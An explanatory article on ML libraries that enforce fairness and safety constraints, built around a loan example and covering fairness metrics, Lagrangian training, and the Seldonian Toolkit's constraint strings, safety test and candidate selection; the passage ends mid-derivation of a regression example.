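# Software libraries for enforcing safety and fairness constraints in machine learning

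## What does it mean to enforce a constraint on a learned model?

A machine learning program derives a rule for making predictions from records of past cases. Banks use such rules to judge who will repay a loan, and employers use them to sort résumés. The developer normally gives the program a single goal, to keep its errors small, which does not limit how the errors are distributed between women and men or how much harm a wrong answer may do. Since the late 2010s, universities and companies have published free software libraries that let a developer write such a limit as a formula and train a model under it. Among the best known are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft; AI Fairness 360 from IBM; TensorFlow Constrained Optimization from Google; Cooper, which is for training neural networks; and the Seldonian Toolkit from the University of Massachusetts. Enforcing a limit means something different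 in each library, as a small loan example can show.

### A loan model and its parts

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers that list each one's income, debts, sex, and whether they repaid. It wants a model that uses a new applicant's details to estimate their probability of repayment, and it will approve anyone whose probability is above one half. A simple model multiplies each detail by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights are the model's parameters, written together as θ.

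Training searches for a θ that gives a small loss, where the loss measures the model's errors as a single number. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gives a borrower a 0.9 probability of repaying, that borrower adds 0.11 to the total loss if they repay and 2.30 if they default.

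The records used in this search are the training data. The bank keeps the rest as held-out data, to check how well the finished model works on people whose records were not used to choose θ. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, a worked loan example for the Seldonian Toolkit, uses a public German dataset of 1,000 people and keeps 600 of them out of training. The toolkit uses this large share of the data for a statistical test of the finished model.

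### Three ways to compare two groups

Suppose the bank tests its model on 100 men and 100 women whose outcomes it knows. Of the men, 60 repaid and 40 defaulted, and the model approves 54 of those who repaid and 6 of those who defaulted. Of the women, 50 repaid and 50 defaulted, and the model approves 40 of those who repaid and 5 of those who defaulted. Ŷ = 1 denotes an approval, Y = 1 a repaid loan, and A the sensitive attribute, here sex. Three rates can be calculated from these counts.

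| Rate | Formula for group a | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rate (PR) | Pr(Ŷ = 1 given A = a) | 60/100 = 0.60 | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| True positive rate | Pr(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, A = a) | 54/60 = 0.90 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Pr(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0, A = a) | 6/40 = 0.15 | 5/50 = 0.10 |

Demographic parity means that the positive rates are equal: PR(men) = PR(women). Exact equality is rarely practical, so developers set a tolerance. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues) uses a loan example with the constraint |PR(men) − PR(women)| − 0.15 ≤ 0. The bank's model has a gap of exactly 0.15, so it just satisfies the constraint.

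The disparate impact metric is the ratio of the same two rates. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, count a ratio PR(women)/PR(men) of 0.8 or less as disparate impact. The bank's ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the model that passed the earlier test fails this one on the same decisions. The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If a bank approves 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of approvals is about 0.95, while the ratio of refusals is 0.5. In the Seldonian loan tutorial, the positive class is "high credit risk", so the tutorial's limit of 0.9 applies to predictions that hurt the applicant.

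Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds instead, under which both the true positive rates and the false positive rates must match:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, A = men) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, A = women), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The bank's gaps are 0.10 and 0.05. The function described in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* returns the larger, 0.10. Equal opportunity, a weaker version of the constraint, compares only the true positive rates, so it covers only the people who would repay.

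The choice between these definitions reflects a disagreement about what is fair. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified men and random women at the same rate, and that parity can rule out a perfect model. In the bank's data, a perfect model would approve 60 men and 50 women, which meets equalized odds exactly but leaves a parity gap of 0.10. A model can therefore meet equalized odds and miss parity, although Fairlearn's guide describes equalized odds as the stricter of the two. Equalized odds, however, treats the recorded outcomes as a fair standard. If women defaulted more often because the bank had offered them worse terms, a model could have equal error rates for men and women and still perpetuate that harm. Fairlearn suggests demographic parity for data with known biases of this kind.

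Legal questions can't be settled by any of these numbers alone. The 0.8 threshold comes from US employment regulation, which allows for evidence from a longer period where the numbers are too small to be reliable, according to the text reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). Feldman and colleagues leave statistical significance out of their definition. For loans, the gap between these measures and the law has grown. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its equal-credit regulation and declared that the statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Two organisations sued over the change on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump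 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

### Measuring, penalising, constraining, certifying

Deleting the sex column is not a reliable remedy, because other columns can stand in for it. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes a simulation in which ordinary regression predicts job applicants' aptitude from a résumé score, without access to their group. True aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the résumé score is aptitude plus noise. Over 10,000 simulated training sets of 1,000 people each, the fitted lines favoured group B over group A by 0.67 on average, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. An infinite dataset would give the same gap. Minimizing squared error causes it, because with a noisy score this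 pulls every prediction toward the middle, which underrates the stronger group and overrates the weaker one. To get a different result, the developer has to add something to the procedure.

At a minimum, a library can measure a model's behavior without changing it. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* introduces MetricFrame, which takes the true outcomes, the predictions and the sensitive attribute, and helps quantify how errors differ between groups. If the gap is 0.15, for example, the developer decides what to do about it.

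A library can also penalise violations by training the model to minimise the loss plus λ times the size of the violation, where the developer picks the weight λ. A λ that is too small leaves the violation in place, and one that is too large reduces accuracy unnecessarily. In the résumé simulation, Thomas and colleagues needed a λ of about 4.9 to bring the average gap under 0.1. They could find that value only by averaging results over 1,000 fresh training sets, which no bank has. They argue that a limit is easier to choose than a weight because it comes in units that the user already understands. For example, a lending officer can have an opinion about a 15-point gap in approval rates before any training takes place.

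To constrain training is to accept the limit itself and let the program find the weight. The usual tool is the Lagrangian, and a model with one parameter shows how it works. Let the loss be (θ − 3)² and let the limit be θ ≤ 1, which in the standard form is g(θ) = θ − 1 ≤ 0. Without the limit the best θ is 3. With it, the best permitted θ is 1, at a loss of 4. The Lagrangian joins the two in one expression,

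L(θ, λ) = (θ − 3)² + λ(θ − 1), with λ ≥ 0,

and λ now goes by the name of Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, the minimum over θ lies where the slope 2(θ − 3) + λ equals zero, at θ = 3 − λ/2. A λ of 2 gives θ = 2, which breaks the limit. A λ of 10 gives θ = −2, which obeys it by a wide margin and drives the loss up to 25. Only λ = 4 gives θ = 1.

The program can find the multiplier of 4 by itself. It starts at λ = 0, where θ = 3 exceeds the limit by 2. It adds the excess to λ and minimises again, which gives θ = 2 and an excess of 1. Repeating this takes λ through 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 toward 4, while θ approaches 1. If θ fell below 1, the excess would be negative and λ would decrease. The final multiplier also gives the rate at which loosening the limit lowers the loss. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss from 4 to 3.61, a drop of roughly four times the 0.1 change in the limit.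 A neural network's loss is not a simple bowl like this one, and convergence can be much less regular.

Certification happens after training. The library estimates the constrained quantity on held-out data, allowing for sampling error. It gives the developer the model if the limit holds with a stated confidence, and no model otherwise.

### Why the training data cannot settle it

A model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it badly on the bank's future applicants. Suppose the model's true gap in approval rates between men and women, over everyone who might apply, is 0.15. In samples of 100 men and 100 women, the observed gap will vary around that value with a standard error of about 0.07, so in roughly one sample in forty it will be 0.01 or below. The bank would then wrongly conclude that the model approves men and women at nearly equal rates.

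Training makes this worse because it searches through many models. If the program compares 100 models that all have a true gap of 0.15, on average about two of them will show almost no gap on the data at hand, and a program designed to find small gaps will select those. Thomas and colleagues report this behaviour in their experiments with penalised methods. With little data, even large values of λ produced models that discriminated substantially on new cases. They also show that testing every candidate on the same data does not fix the problem. If each of N candidates has a chance δ of passing wrongly, the chance of ending up with a bad one can be as high as N × δ, which reaches 1 at 20 candidates when δ = 0.05.

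Testing on held-out people removes the effect of the search, provided that the bank tests only one finished model on them. The sampling error of 0.07 remains. To be about 95% confident that the true gap is below 0.15, a bank with 200 held-out people needs to observe a gap of no more than about 0.03. With 20,000, it can accept a gap of nearly 0.14. A model whose true gap is below 0.15 can therefore fail certification because the bank has too few held-out people.

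### What the probability is about

Thomas and colleagues turned this into a requirement on the learning algorithm. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who works with probabilistic predictions. An algorithm is Seldonian if, for each constraint g that the user supplies,

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the entire dataset, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model it returns when run on D. The function g measures how much a model θ violates the limit across the whole population the data came from, so g(θ) > 0 means the model breaks the limit for that population. The user picks δ, the largest acceptable probability of ending up with such a model.

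D is the only random quantity in the formula. Suppose 1,000 banks each have their own sample of borrowers from the same population, and all run the same algorithm with δ = 0.05. At most about 50 of them should receive a model that breaks the limit. The 5% is not the chance that a given applicant is treated unfairly, and it does not mean that a model is fair to 95% of applicants. Once a bank has its model, whether the limit holds is no longer random. The definition of g can include a separate probability. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, g(θ) ≤ 0 means that a tumour classifier misses a malignant tumour with a probability of at most 0.1%, where the probability is over patients rather than datasets.

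A Seldonian algorithm may return No Solution Found (NSF) instead of a model, and NSF never counts as a violation. So δ limits the share of all datasets that lead to a bad model, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the share of returned models that are bad. If 900 of the 1,000 banks received NSF and 50 of the other 100 received a model that violates the constraint, the requirement would still hold even though half of the models in use were bad. The chances of failure can also add up across constraints, so two constraints at δ = 0.05 each can leave a 10% chance that at least one fails, unless the user combines them into a single constraint.

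The algorithm's designer is responsible for proving the inequality, and the user supplies only g and δ. Exact proofs tend to need a lot of data, so many implementations rely on approximations such as Student's t-test. Thomas and colleagues call such implementations quasi-Seldonian, and the loan tutorial is an example.

The requirement was published before the software. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues stated it in 2017 in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, followed by the *Science* report in 2019 and the toolkit paper by Hoag and colleagues in 2023. The toolkit measures, constrains training and certifies. Fairlearn, whose main training method dates from 2018 and toolkit report from 2020, measures and constrains. Its *Credit Loan Decisions* example trains an ordinary model, assesses it and then compares two corrected versions. AI Fairness 360, from 2018, measures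 and offers corrections at three points, in the data, in training and in the finished predictions. Its credit tutorial checks for bias, mitigates it and checks again. Its training-stage methods include penalties, but a correction to the data fits none of the four headings well. TensorFlow Constrained Optimization and Cooper constrain training and leave certification to the developer. Hoag and colleagues cite two literature reviews in which only Seldonian algorithms came with high-confidence guarantees. This claim favors their own toolkit, but it agrees with how the other four libraries work.

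## How does a user state a constraint?

In the Seldonian Toolkit, a user states a behavioural constraint in two parts: a text formula, known as the constraint string, and a value of δ. For the bank in the loan example, the string could be

`abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`

with δ = 0.05. This is the 15-point limit on the gap in approval rates, and the bank accepts a 5% chance of failure. The toolkit's documentation calls δ the "confidence level", which invites a mistake. For 99.9% confidence the user must enter 0.001, as Hoag and colleagues do in their loan example. Someone who enters 0.95 has accepted a 95% chance of failure.

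### The constraint language

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* allows five kinds of text in a constraint string: the arithmetic operators +, -, * and /; the functions min, max, abs and exp; constants such as 0.15; the names of measure functions; and one inequality sign, <= or >=. According to the toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree* page, the code that reads the strings also has methods for logarithms and powers, but the *Overview* does not list them.

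The inequality sign is optional. The software treats "Mean_Squared_Error <= 4.0", "4.0 >= Mean_Squared_Error" and "Mean_Squared_Error - 4.0" as the same constraint, because it requires any expression without a sign to be at most zero. A user who omits the sign therefore has to order the terms to fit that rule. For example, "0.88 - TPR" keeps the true positive rate (TPR) at 0.88 or above. A strict < or >, an equals sign on its own, or a second inequality causes an error. The user can keep the positive rate (PR) between 0.3 and 0.5 by writing "abs(PR - 0.4) <= 0.1", but not "0.3 <= PR <= 0.5".

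A measure function is a statistic that the software estimates from the data. The built-in ones for classification include PR and the true and false positive rates. For regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as a house price, they include the mean squared error. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a rule for choosing actions (a policy), J_pi_new is the expected performance of the new policy. The built-in statistics are averages. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.zhat_funcs* module calculates one value per record, such as the squared error of one prediction, and the toolkit bounds the mean of these values.

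A user restricts a measure function to one group by adding a vertical bar and a column name, with the whole expression in parentheses. For example, (PR | [M]) is the positive rate among records where column M equals 1, while PR alone is the rate across all records. This works only in supervised learning, where each record comes with the correct answer.

The string at the start of this section takes the positive rate for men, subtracts the rate for women, ignores the sign of the result and requires it to be no more than 0.15. The disparate-impact constraint looks more complicated:

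`0.8 - min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]), (PR | [F])/(PR | [M]))`

Under this constraint, each group's positive rate must be at least 80% of the other's. The string contains both ratios because the user may not know which group will have the lower rate. The bank's ratios are 0.75 and its inverse, 1.33, so the string evaluates to 0.05, which violates the constraint.

Columns listed in the same brackets are combined with "and". If R1 is the column for one racial group, (FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2 limits the false positive rate for women in that group to 20%. Without such a limit, the rate can be low for women overall and for the racial group overall but high for women in the group. The language has no equivalent for "or", and it can't select people under 25 from a column of ages. In both cases, the user has to add a column of zeros and ones to the data first.

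Two sexes and two racial groups make four combinations, and a user may want the positive rates for all four to lie within 15 percentage points of each other. The functions min and max take two arguments each, but the user can nest them. If a, b, c and d are the four rates, the constraint is max(max(a, b), max(c, d)) - min(min(a, b), min(c, d)) <= 0.15. The formula for ten groups would be much longer.

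### From string to parse tree

The toolkit turns each string into a parse tree, a diagram of the order in which to do the calculation. It first moves everything to the left of the inequality, which gives the function g, and then uses Python's own syntax reader to break g into steps. For the 15-point constraint the result is:

```
            -
          /   \
       abs     0.15
        |
        -
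      /   \
PR | [M]   PR | [F]
```

The measure functions at the bottom of the tree are the base nodes. The software has to estimate only these from data, and it calculates everything above them with arithmetic.

The tree lets users constrain the ratio of two approval rates, which does not fit the regression algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published. That algorithm requires the user to supply a sample statistic whose expected value is g(θ), and the expected ratio of two sample rates generally differs from the true ratio. Suppose the men's rate is exactly 0.60 and the women's true rate is 0.45, but half of all samples show 0.40 for the women and half show 0.50. The sample ratios are 1.50 and 1.20, which average 1.35, while the true ratio is 1.33. The University of Massachusetts' *Advanced Topics* tutorial credits Stephen Giguere with the solution, which is to estimate the two rates separately,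 put a confidence interval around each, and combine the intervals according to the user's formula.

Each interval has some chance of being wrong, so the toolkit divides δ among the base nodes, equally by default or in shares the user sets. With δ = 0.05 and equal shares, the two positive rates in the tree get 0.025 each. The disparate-impact string contains each rate twice, but the software counts only distinct base nodes, so each rate still gets 0.025. Four distinct rates would get 0.0125 each. A smaller share means a wider interval, so a constraint that covers more groups generally needs more data.

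Only the upper bound on g decides whether a model passes, so the software works out which ends of the intervals it needs to compute that bound. For "Mean_Squared_Error - 4.0" it needs an upper bound on the error, and for "0.88 - TPR" it needs a lower bound on the true positive rate. For a difference inside abs, it needs both ends of both intervals.

### The specification object

A specification object, or spec, gathers everything the algorithm needs for a run. Its main contents are the dataset, the model and the parse trees, each of which carries its own δ. A metadata file supplies the column names and identifies the label to predict and the sensitive attributes. If a string contains (PR | [M]), then M must appear in that file both as a column and as a sensitive attribute. In code, the bank's constraint would enter like this:

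```python
parse_trees = make_parse_trees_from_constraints(
    ["abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15"],
    [0.05],
    regime="supervised_learning",
    sub_regime="classification",
    columns=["M", "F", "income", "debts", "repaid"])
```

The spec also holds technical settings, such as the training method and the share of data reserved for the safety test. A helper function fills in defaults for most of these. For classification, the defaults include logistic regression, the kind of weighted-sum model the bank uses, and log loss. The developer then passes the spec to the algorithm and calls run(), which returns either the model's parameters or "NSF".

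### The graphical interface and its presets

Hoag and colleagues built a graphical interface for users such as doctors and hiring managers, who know what unfair or unsafe means in their field but may not write code. The user uploads a data file, drags blocks to build the formula, enters δ and saves the spec. Clicking on a measure function opens a list of sensitive attributes. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation*, the user must first download the code and start a local web server from the command line, so a hiring manager will probably need a developer's help to begin.

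Five buttons insert common fairness constraints for classification, which the user can edit. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* gives the same five definitions for an experiment on predicting students' grades, each with δ = 0.05. The table applies the tutorial's limits to the bank's observed rates. FNR is the false negative rate, here the share of people who would repay but whom the model refuses.

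| Constraint | Requirement in the tutorial | Bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Smaller of the two PR ratios ≥ 0.8 | 0.75 (violated) |
| Demographic parity | Gap in PR ≤ 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Equalized odds | Gap in FNR + gap in FPR ≤ 0.35 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap in FNR ≤ 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Predictive equality | Gap in FPR ≤ 0.2 | 0.05 |

The same constraint name can refer to different formulas. For equalized odds, the tutorial adds the FNR and FPR gaps, which gives the bank's model 0.15 instead of the 0.10 it scores on Fairlearn's metric. Under the tutorial's limits, a model with an FNR gap of 0.30 and no FPR gap would satisfy equalized odds but violate equal opportunity, which is supposed to be the weaker requirement. Users should read the formula that a preset produces. If the user has listed fewer than two sensitive attributes, the preset fills in M and F,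 even if the data has no columns with those names.

### Adding a new measure

A developer can extend the language in two ways. The first is to write a custom measure function, which calculates a new value for each record. The toolkit then bounds the mean of these values, as it does for built-in measure functions. A bank could use this to limit the average amount of money it loses per applicant. The second is to write a custom base node, which lets the developer constrain a quantity other than the mean or calculate the bounds differently.

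Suppose a model predicts 100 house prices, and its squared error is 1 for 90 of them and 31 for the other 10. The mean squared error is 4.0, which meets a limit of 4.0 even though a tenth of the predictions are very poor. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.CVaRSQeBaseNode* page describes a base node that instead bounds the average of the worst 10% of squared errors, which is 31 here. The toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.MEDCustomBaseNode* page describes another base node, which pairs male and female records and calculates the difference in error within each pair, so that a comparison of two averages becomes a single average.

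Custom base nodes make the language much more flexible, but the developer who writes one is responsible for getting its statistical bound right. If the bound is wrong, the guarantee for any constraint that uses the node is wrong too.

### Labelling bad outcomes

Some users can recognise a bad outcome more easily than they can write a formula for it. The University of Massachusetts tutorial describes an interface in which they mark outcomes as undesirable (1) or not (0). If U is the undesirable outcome, θ the new model and θ_cur the one currently in use, the average difference between their labels estimates

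g(θ) = Pr(U given θ) − Pr(U given θ_cur).

Requiring g(θ) ≤ 0 means the new model must not make the bad outcome more frequent. The user can replace the second term with a fixed number, such as 0.01, to set an absolute limit on how often the outcome occurs.

How much work this takes depends on the problem. In reinforcement learning, the user labels only what actually happened. In classification, they may have to label every prediction the model could make about each person. For the bank's 1,000 borrowers and two possible decisions, that means 2,000 labels. In regression, the number of possible predictions is infinite, so the user has to supply a function that assigns the labels, and labelling loses most of its advantage over writing a formula.

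Thomas and colleagues use insulin dosing as their example. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. A doctor could score a day as −1 if hypoglycaemia occurred and 0 otherwise, without knowing how often a new dosing policy would cause it. But their own experiment used a graded score that penalised more dangerous blood sugar levels more heavily.

The Seldonian Toolkit's version of the problem, its *Example* on diabetes treatment, also uses a graded score, in the string `J_pi_new_US_[1] >= -5.4`. "US" names the method for estimating a new policy's score from days under the old one, and `[1]` selects an additional score that counts only low blood sugar. Readings at or above 108 mg/dL score zero. Below that, the code raises the shortfall to the fifth power, so a reading of 70 subtracts about 1.2 points and a reading of 54 about 6.9. The simulated patient averaged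 about −5.4 under the initial policy, and the constraint requires the new policy to do at least as well.

This score treats one reading of 54 as being as bad as nearly six readings of 70, a medical judgement that the constraint string does not show. The score is also an average, so a policy that causes a few very bad days can pass if the other days are good enough. A yes-or-no label avoids the hidden weighting, but only by treating every case of hypoglycaemia as equally bad.

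### Named objects and handwritten code

In Fairlearn, the developer chooses a ready-made object such as DemographicParity or EqualizedOdds instead of writing a formula, sets its tolerance, and passes it to the training method along with the sensitive attribute. The code is no longer for ten groups than for two. But the developer still has to know what the tolerance refers to. DemographicParity compares each group's rate with the overall rate. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of male and female applicants and its model approves 52.5% of them overall, with a 15-point gap between men and women. Each group's approval rate is 7.5 points from the overall rate, so the model meets a tolerance of 0.075.

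Fairlearn also limits developers to its built-in definitions unless they write a new class, which takes more knowledge of the library than writing a constraint string. According to the Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, Fairlearn has added support for more of the five definitions since version 0.2.0, the version Thomas and colleagues tested. Developers do not set a δ, because Fairlearn does not certify the result.

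Cooper works with PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. It has no list of constraints, so the developer writes code that calculates the loss and the size of the violation at each training step. The violation is positive when the model breaks the constraint. For the bank, the code could take the average approval probability for men, subtract the average for women, take the absolute value and subtract 0.15. A constraint can use almost any quantity that PyTorch can calculate, including properties of the network itself, such as the total size of its weights, for which the Seldonian Toolkit has no built-in measure function.

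This freedom makes errors hard to spot. If the developer reverses a sign, training will push the gap above 0.15 instead of below it. The Seldonian Toolkit's parser would also accept a reversed inequality, but a lending officer is more likely to notice it in a one-line formula than in a training script.

### Harms without a formula

All of these approaches need a number to limit. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a seven-year-old's finger in 2022. Anyone watching could see the harm, but to write a constraint against it, a user would have to describe it in terms of what the robot's sensors record. Hoag and colleagues think the toolkit should let users rule out such behaviour even when it is hard to describe this way. Labelling comes closest to allowing this, but there would have been nothing to label before the first injury. The University of Massachusetts tutorial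 lists stating constraints through ordinary-language instructions and user demonstrations among the open problems.

Other harms are not recorded in the dataset. The bank's records show who defaulted, but not who was too discouraged to apply or who borrowed from a loan shark after the bank refused them a loan. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

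Even with complete data, the built-in measure functions describe groups, while many complaints about unfairness come from individuals. If a model approves one woman and refuses another who is better qualified, swapping the two decisions does not change (PR | [F]).

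## How does the Seldonian Engine choose a candidate model?

The Seldonian Engine, the toolkit's core library, first splits the dataset into candidate data and safety data. Candidate selection trains one model on the candidate data, and the safety test checks that model on the safety data. The loan tutorial's split gives the bank 400 candidate records and 600 safety records.

The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial, explains that the algorithm is Seldonian no matter how it finds the candidate, as long as it does not use the safety data to do so. Candidate selection could pick weights at random and the guarantee would still hold, but the bank would nearly always receive "No Solution Found" (NSF). A better search makes the bank more likely to get a model, and the model more likely to be accurate.

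### Predicting the result of the safety test

Suppose the bank wants to refuse no more than 25% of applicants. The constraint string is `NR <= 0.25`, where NR is the negative rate, and δ is 0.05. The bank's model from the earlier example refuses 47.5% of people, so a model trained only for accuracy would almost certainly fail. Candidate selection therefore looks for the most accurate model among those that are likely to pass.

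To do this, it predicts the upper bound that the safety test will compute for each model it considers:

U(θ) = m(θ) + t × s(θ) / √n_safety

For this constraint, each record has a value of 0.75 if the model refuses the person and −0.25 if it approves them, so the average is the refusal rate minus 0.25. In the formula, m(θ) and s(θ) are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the candidate data, and n_safety is the number of safety records. The multiplier t, about 1.65 here, comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ and n_safety. If U(θ) is at most zero, the Engine predicts that the model will pass.

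The formula uses candidate statistics because the search may not use the safety records themselves. It can still use the size of the safety set, which determines how wide the interval in the safety test will be. A model that refuses 88 of the 400 candidate records, or 22%, has a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.41. Its predicted bound is −0.03 + 0.028 = −0.002, so it qualifies. A model that refuses 23% has a predicted bound of 0.008 and does not. If the formula used the size of the candidate set instead, the interval would be too wide and the search would wrongly reject the 22% model.

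If a constraint uses several measure functions, as the gap between two approval rates does, the Engine predicts an interval for each function and combines the intervals using the parse tree.

### Why the prediction is too optimistic

According to UMass, this prediction can work well when accuracy and the constraint are aligned. When they conflict, the search tends to overestimate its candidate's chance of passing, probably because it overfits the candidate data.

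This can happen with the refusal limit. More accurate models refuse more applicants, so the most accurate model that qualifies will have a predicted bound of almost exactly zero. The safety data are a different sample, and by chance alone they will give a higher bound about half the time. The search makes the model even less likely to pass, because it favours models that do well by chance on the 400 people in the data it uses. If the most accurate model refused only 10% of applicants, neither problem would matter much, because small prediction errors would not bring it near the limit.

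The tutorial's correction, which it openly calls a hack, is to double the width of the interval during candidate selection:

U(θ) = m(θ) + 2 × t × s(θ) / √n_safety

The safety test still uses the single-width interval. Under the doubled interval, the bank's candidate can refuse at most 19.5% of the candidate records, down from 22%, so it can still pass if its refusal rate is somewhat higher on the safety data. With 400 candidate and 600 safety records, this 2.5-point margin is about one standard deviation of the difference between the two samples' refusal rates. A candidate at the predicted limit would pass about 85% of the time instead of 50%, before allowing for the effect of the search. The candidate is less accurate, however, because the bank must approve more people who are likely to default.

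The Engine has a setting for this correction. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's ParseTree page, the code assigns "bound inflation factors" to the base nodes.

Doubling takes no account of how much candidate data there is, although a small candidate set gives a less reliable prediction. *Variants*, the documentation for a separate implementation of the algorithm, proposes adding an allowance for each sample instead:

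√(ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_safety)) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_candidate))

These terms come from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a more conservative bound than Student's t. For a rate between 0 and 1 with δ = 0.05, the total allowance under the 400/600 split is 0.11, close to the 0.10 from doubling. With 100 candidate and 900 safety records, the allowance is 0.16, twice the 0.08 from doubling.

### Searching with a barrier

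The Engine has two ways to search for a candidate. One is black-box optimisation, in which the search program tries a set of weights, receives a score and uses it to decide what to try next. Many black-box methods cannot handle constraints, so the score itself has to rule out models that are likely to fail. UMass' *Candidate Selection* gives code for this. Written as a score to minimise, it is:

- the loss, if every predicted bound is at most zero;
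- 100,000 plus the sum of the positive predicted bounds, otherwise.

The jump to 100,000 is the barrier, which makes any model predicted to fail score worse than any model predicted to pass. The added bounds guide the search among failing models by giving better scores to those closer to the limit. Without them, a model that refuses 60% of applicants and one that refuses 26% would both score 100,000.

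The barrier works only if it is larger than any loss a candidate model is likely to have. If a model predicts house prices in dollars and is typically wrong by $1,000, its mean squared error is about 1,000,000. A model that meets the constraint would then score worse than one that violates it, and the search would pick the one that violates it. A developer who reuses the tutorial's code for this problem has to rescale the prices or raise the barrier.

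UMass uses Powell's method, which adjusts the weights along one direction at a time. The Seldonian Toolkit also offers four other methods. Nelder-Mead moves a small cluster of trial points toward better scores. CG (conjugate gradient) and BFGS follow slopes that they must estimate from small changes in the weights. The jump at the barrier can make those estimates misleading. CMA-ES draws a random batch of models and centres the next batch on the best of them. The Engine supports the barrier only for supervised learning.

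### Gradient descent with multipliers

The other way is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight and takes a small step downhill. The Engine applies it to a Lagrangian whose constraint terms are the predicted upper bounds:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ₁U₁(θ) + … + λₖUₖ(θ)

Here f is the loss, and each of the k constraints has its own Lagrange multiplier. Because the constraint terms contain bounds, the optimizer may still have to change a model that meets the limit on the candidate data. For example, a model that refuses 24% of the bank's candidate records is under the 25% limit, but its predicted bound is above zero, so the constraint's multiplier keeps rising.

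In the one-parameter example earlier, the program found the best θ for each λ before it changed λ. The Engine changes both at every iteration:

θ ← θ − α_θ × (slope of L with respect to θ)

λᵢ ← λᵢ + α_λ × Uᵢ(θ)

The learning rates α_θ and α_λ set the size of the steps. The weights move downhill on L while the multipliers move uphill.

When a constraint conflicts with accuracy, these two movements can make the weights swing back and forth across the limit. The Engine uses Adam, a version of gradient descent that averages recent slopes so steps in opposite directions partly cancel. Adam also scales each step by the recent size of the slopes. The toolkit's developers report that Adam reduced the swings in every problem they had tried.

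The final iteration may not satisfy every predicted bound, so the Engine considers earlier iterations too. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.optimizers.gradient_descent.gradient_descent_adam* page, it chooses the iteration with the lowest loss among those that satisfy all the predicted bounds. If a calculation produces an infinite or undefined number, candidate selection returns NSF. Otherwise it returns a model even if it found none that was likely to pass the safety test, which will then probably reject the model.

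The default settings depend on which part of the code a developer calls. The Adam function has default learning rates of 0.05, while the Seldonian Toolkit's base spec sets them to 0.005, starts each multiplier at 0.5 and runs 200 iterations. The spec also uses gradient descent by default, but the CandidateSelection class, which carries out the search, defaults to the barrier with Powell's method. A normal run takes its settings from the spec, so developers who call the class directly may get a different method from the one they expect.

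Gradient descent works poorly with yes-or-no decisions because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no approvals or refusals, so the refusal rate has a slope of zero almost everywhere. *Variants* solves this by replacing each decision with the model's predicted probability. The constraint then applies to the average probability, which can differ greatly from the actual refusal rate. For example, if a model gives every applicant a 0.52 probability of repaying, the average probability of default is 0.48, but a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 refuses nobody.

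Powell's method can work with a model's decisions directly. Thomas and colleagues used black-box search in their 2019 classification experiments, while the Seldonian Toolkit's replication used gradient descent. The results can therefore differ even when the constraint and the safety test are the same.

### A regression with two limits

Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* runs the Engine on a problem small enough to check by hand. It generates 1,000 points, where X comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y is X plus noise from the same distribution. The model is a straight line that predicts Y from X, and the loss is the mean squared error (MSE). There are two constraints, each with δ = 0.1:

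```
Mean_Squared_Error >= 1.25
Mean_Squared_Error <= 2.0
```

The tutorial requires the model's error to stay above a minimum so that the constraint conflicts with the loss, as a fairness constraint might. Users would not normally set such a requirement.

For data like these, a line with intercept b and slope m has a true MSE of 1 + b² + (1 − m)². The best line has b = 0 and m = 1, which gives an MSE of 1 and breaks the lower limit. Lines with an MSE of exactly 1.25 satisfy b² + (1 − m)² = 0.25, a circle of possible weights centered on those of the best line. The problem therefore has no single correct answer, and different starting points can lead to quite different lines.

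If the interval widths are left out, the Lagrangian is

L = MSE + λ₁(1.25 − MSE) + λ₂(MSE − 2.0)

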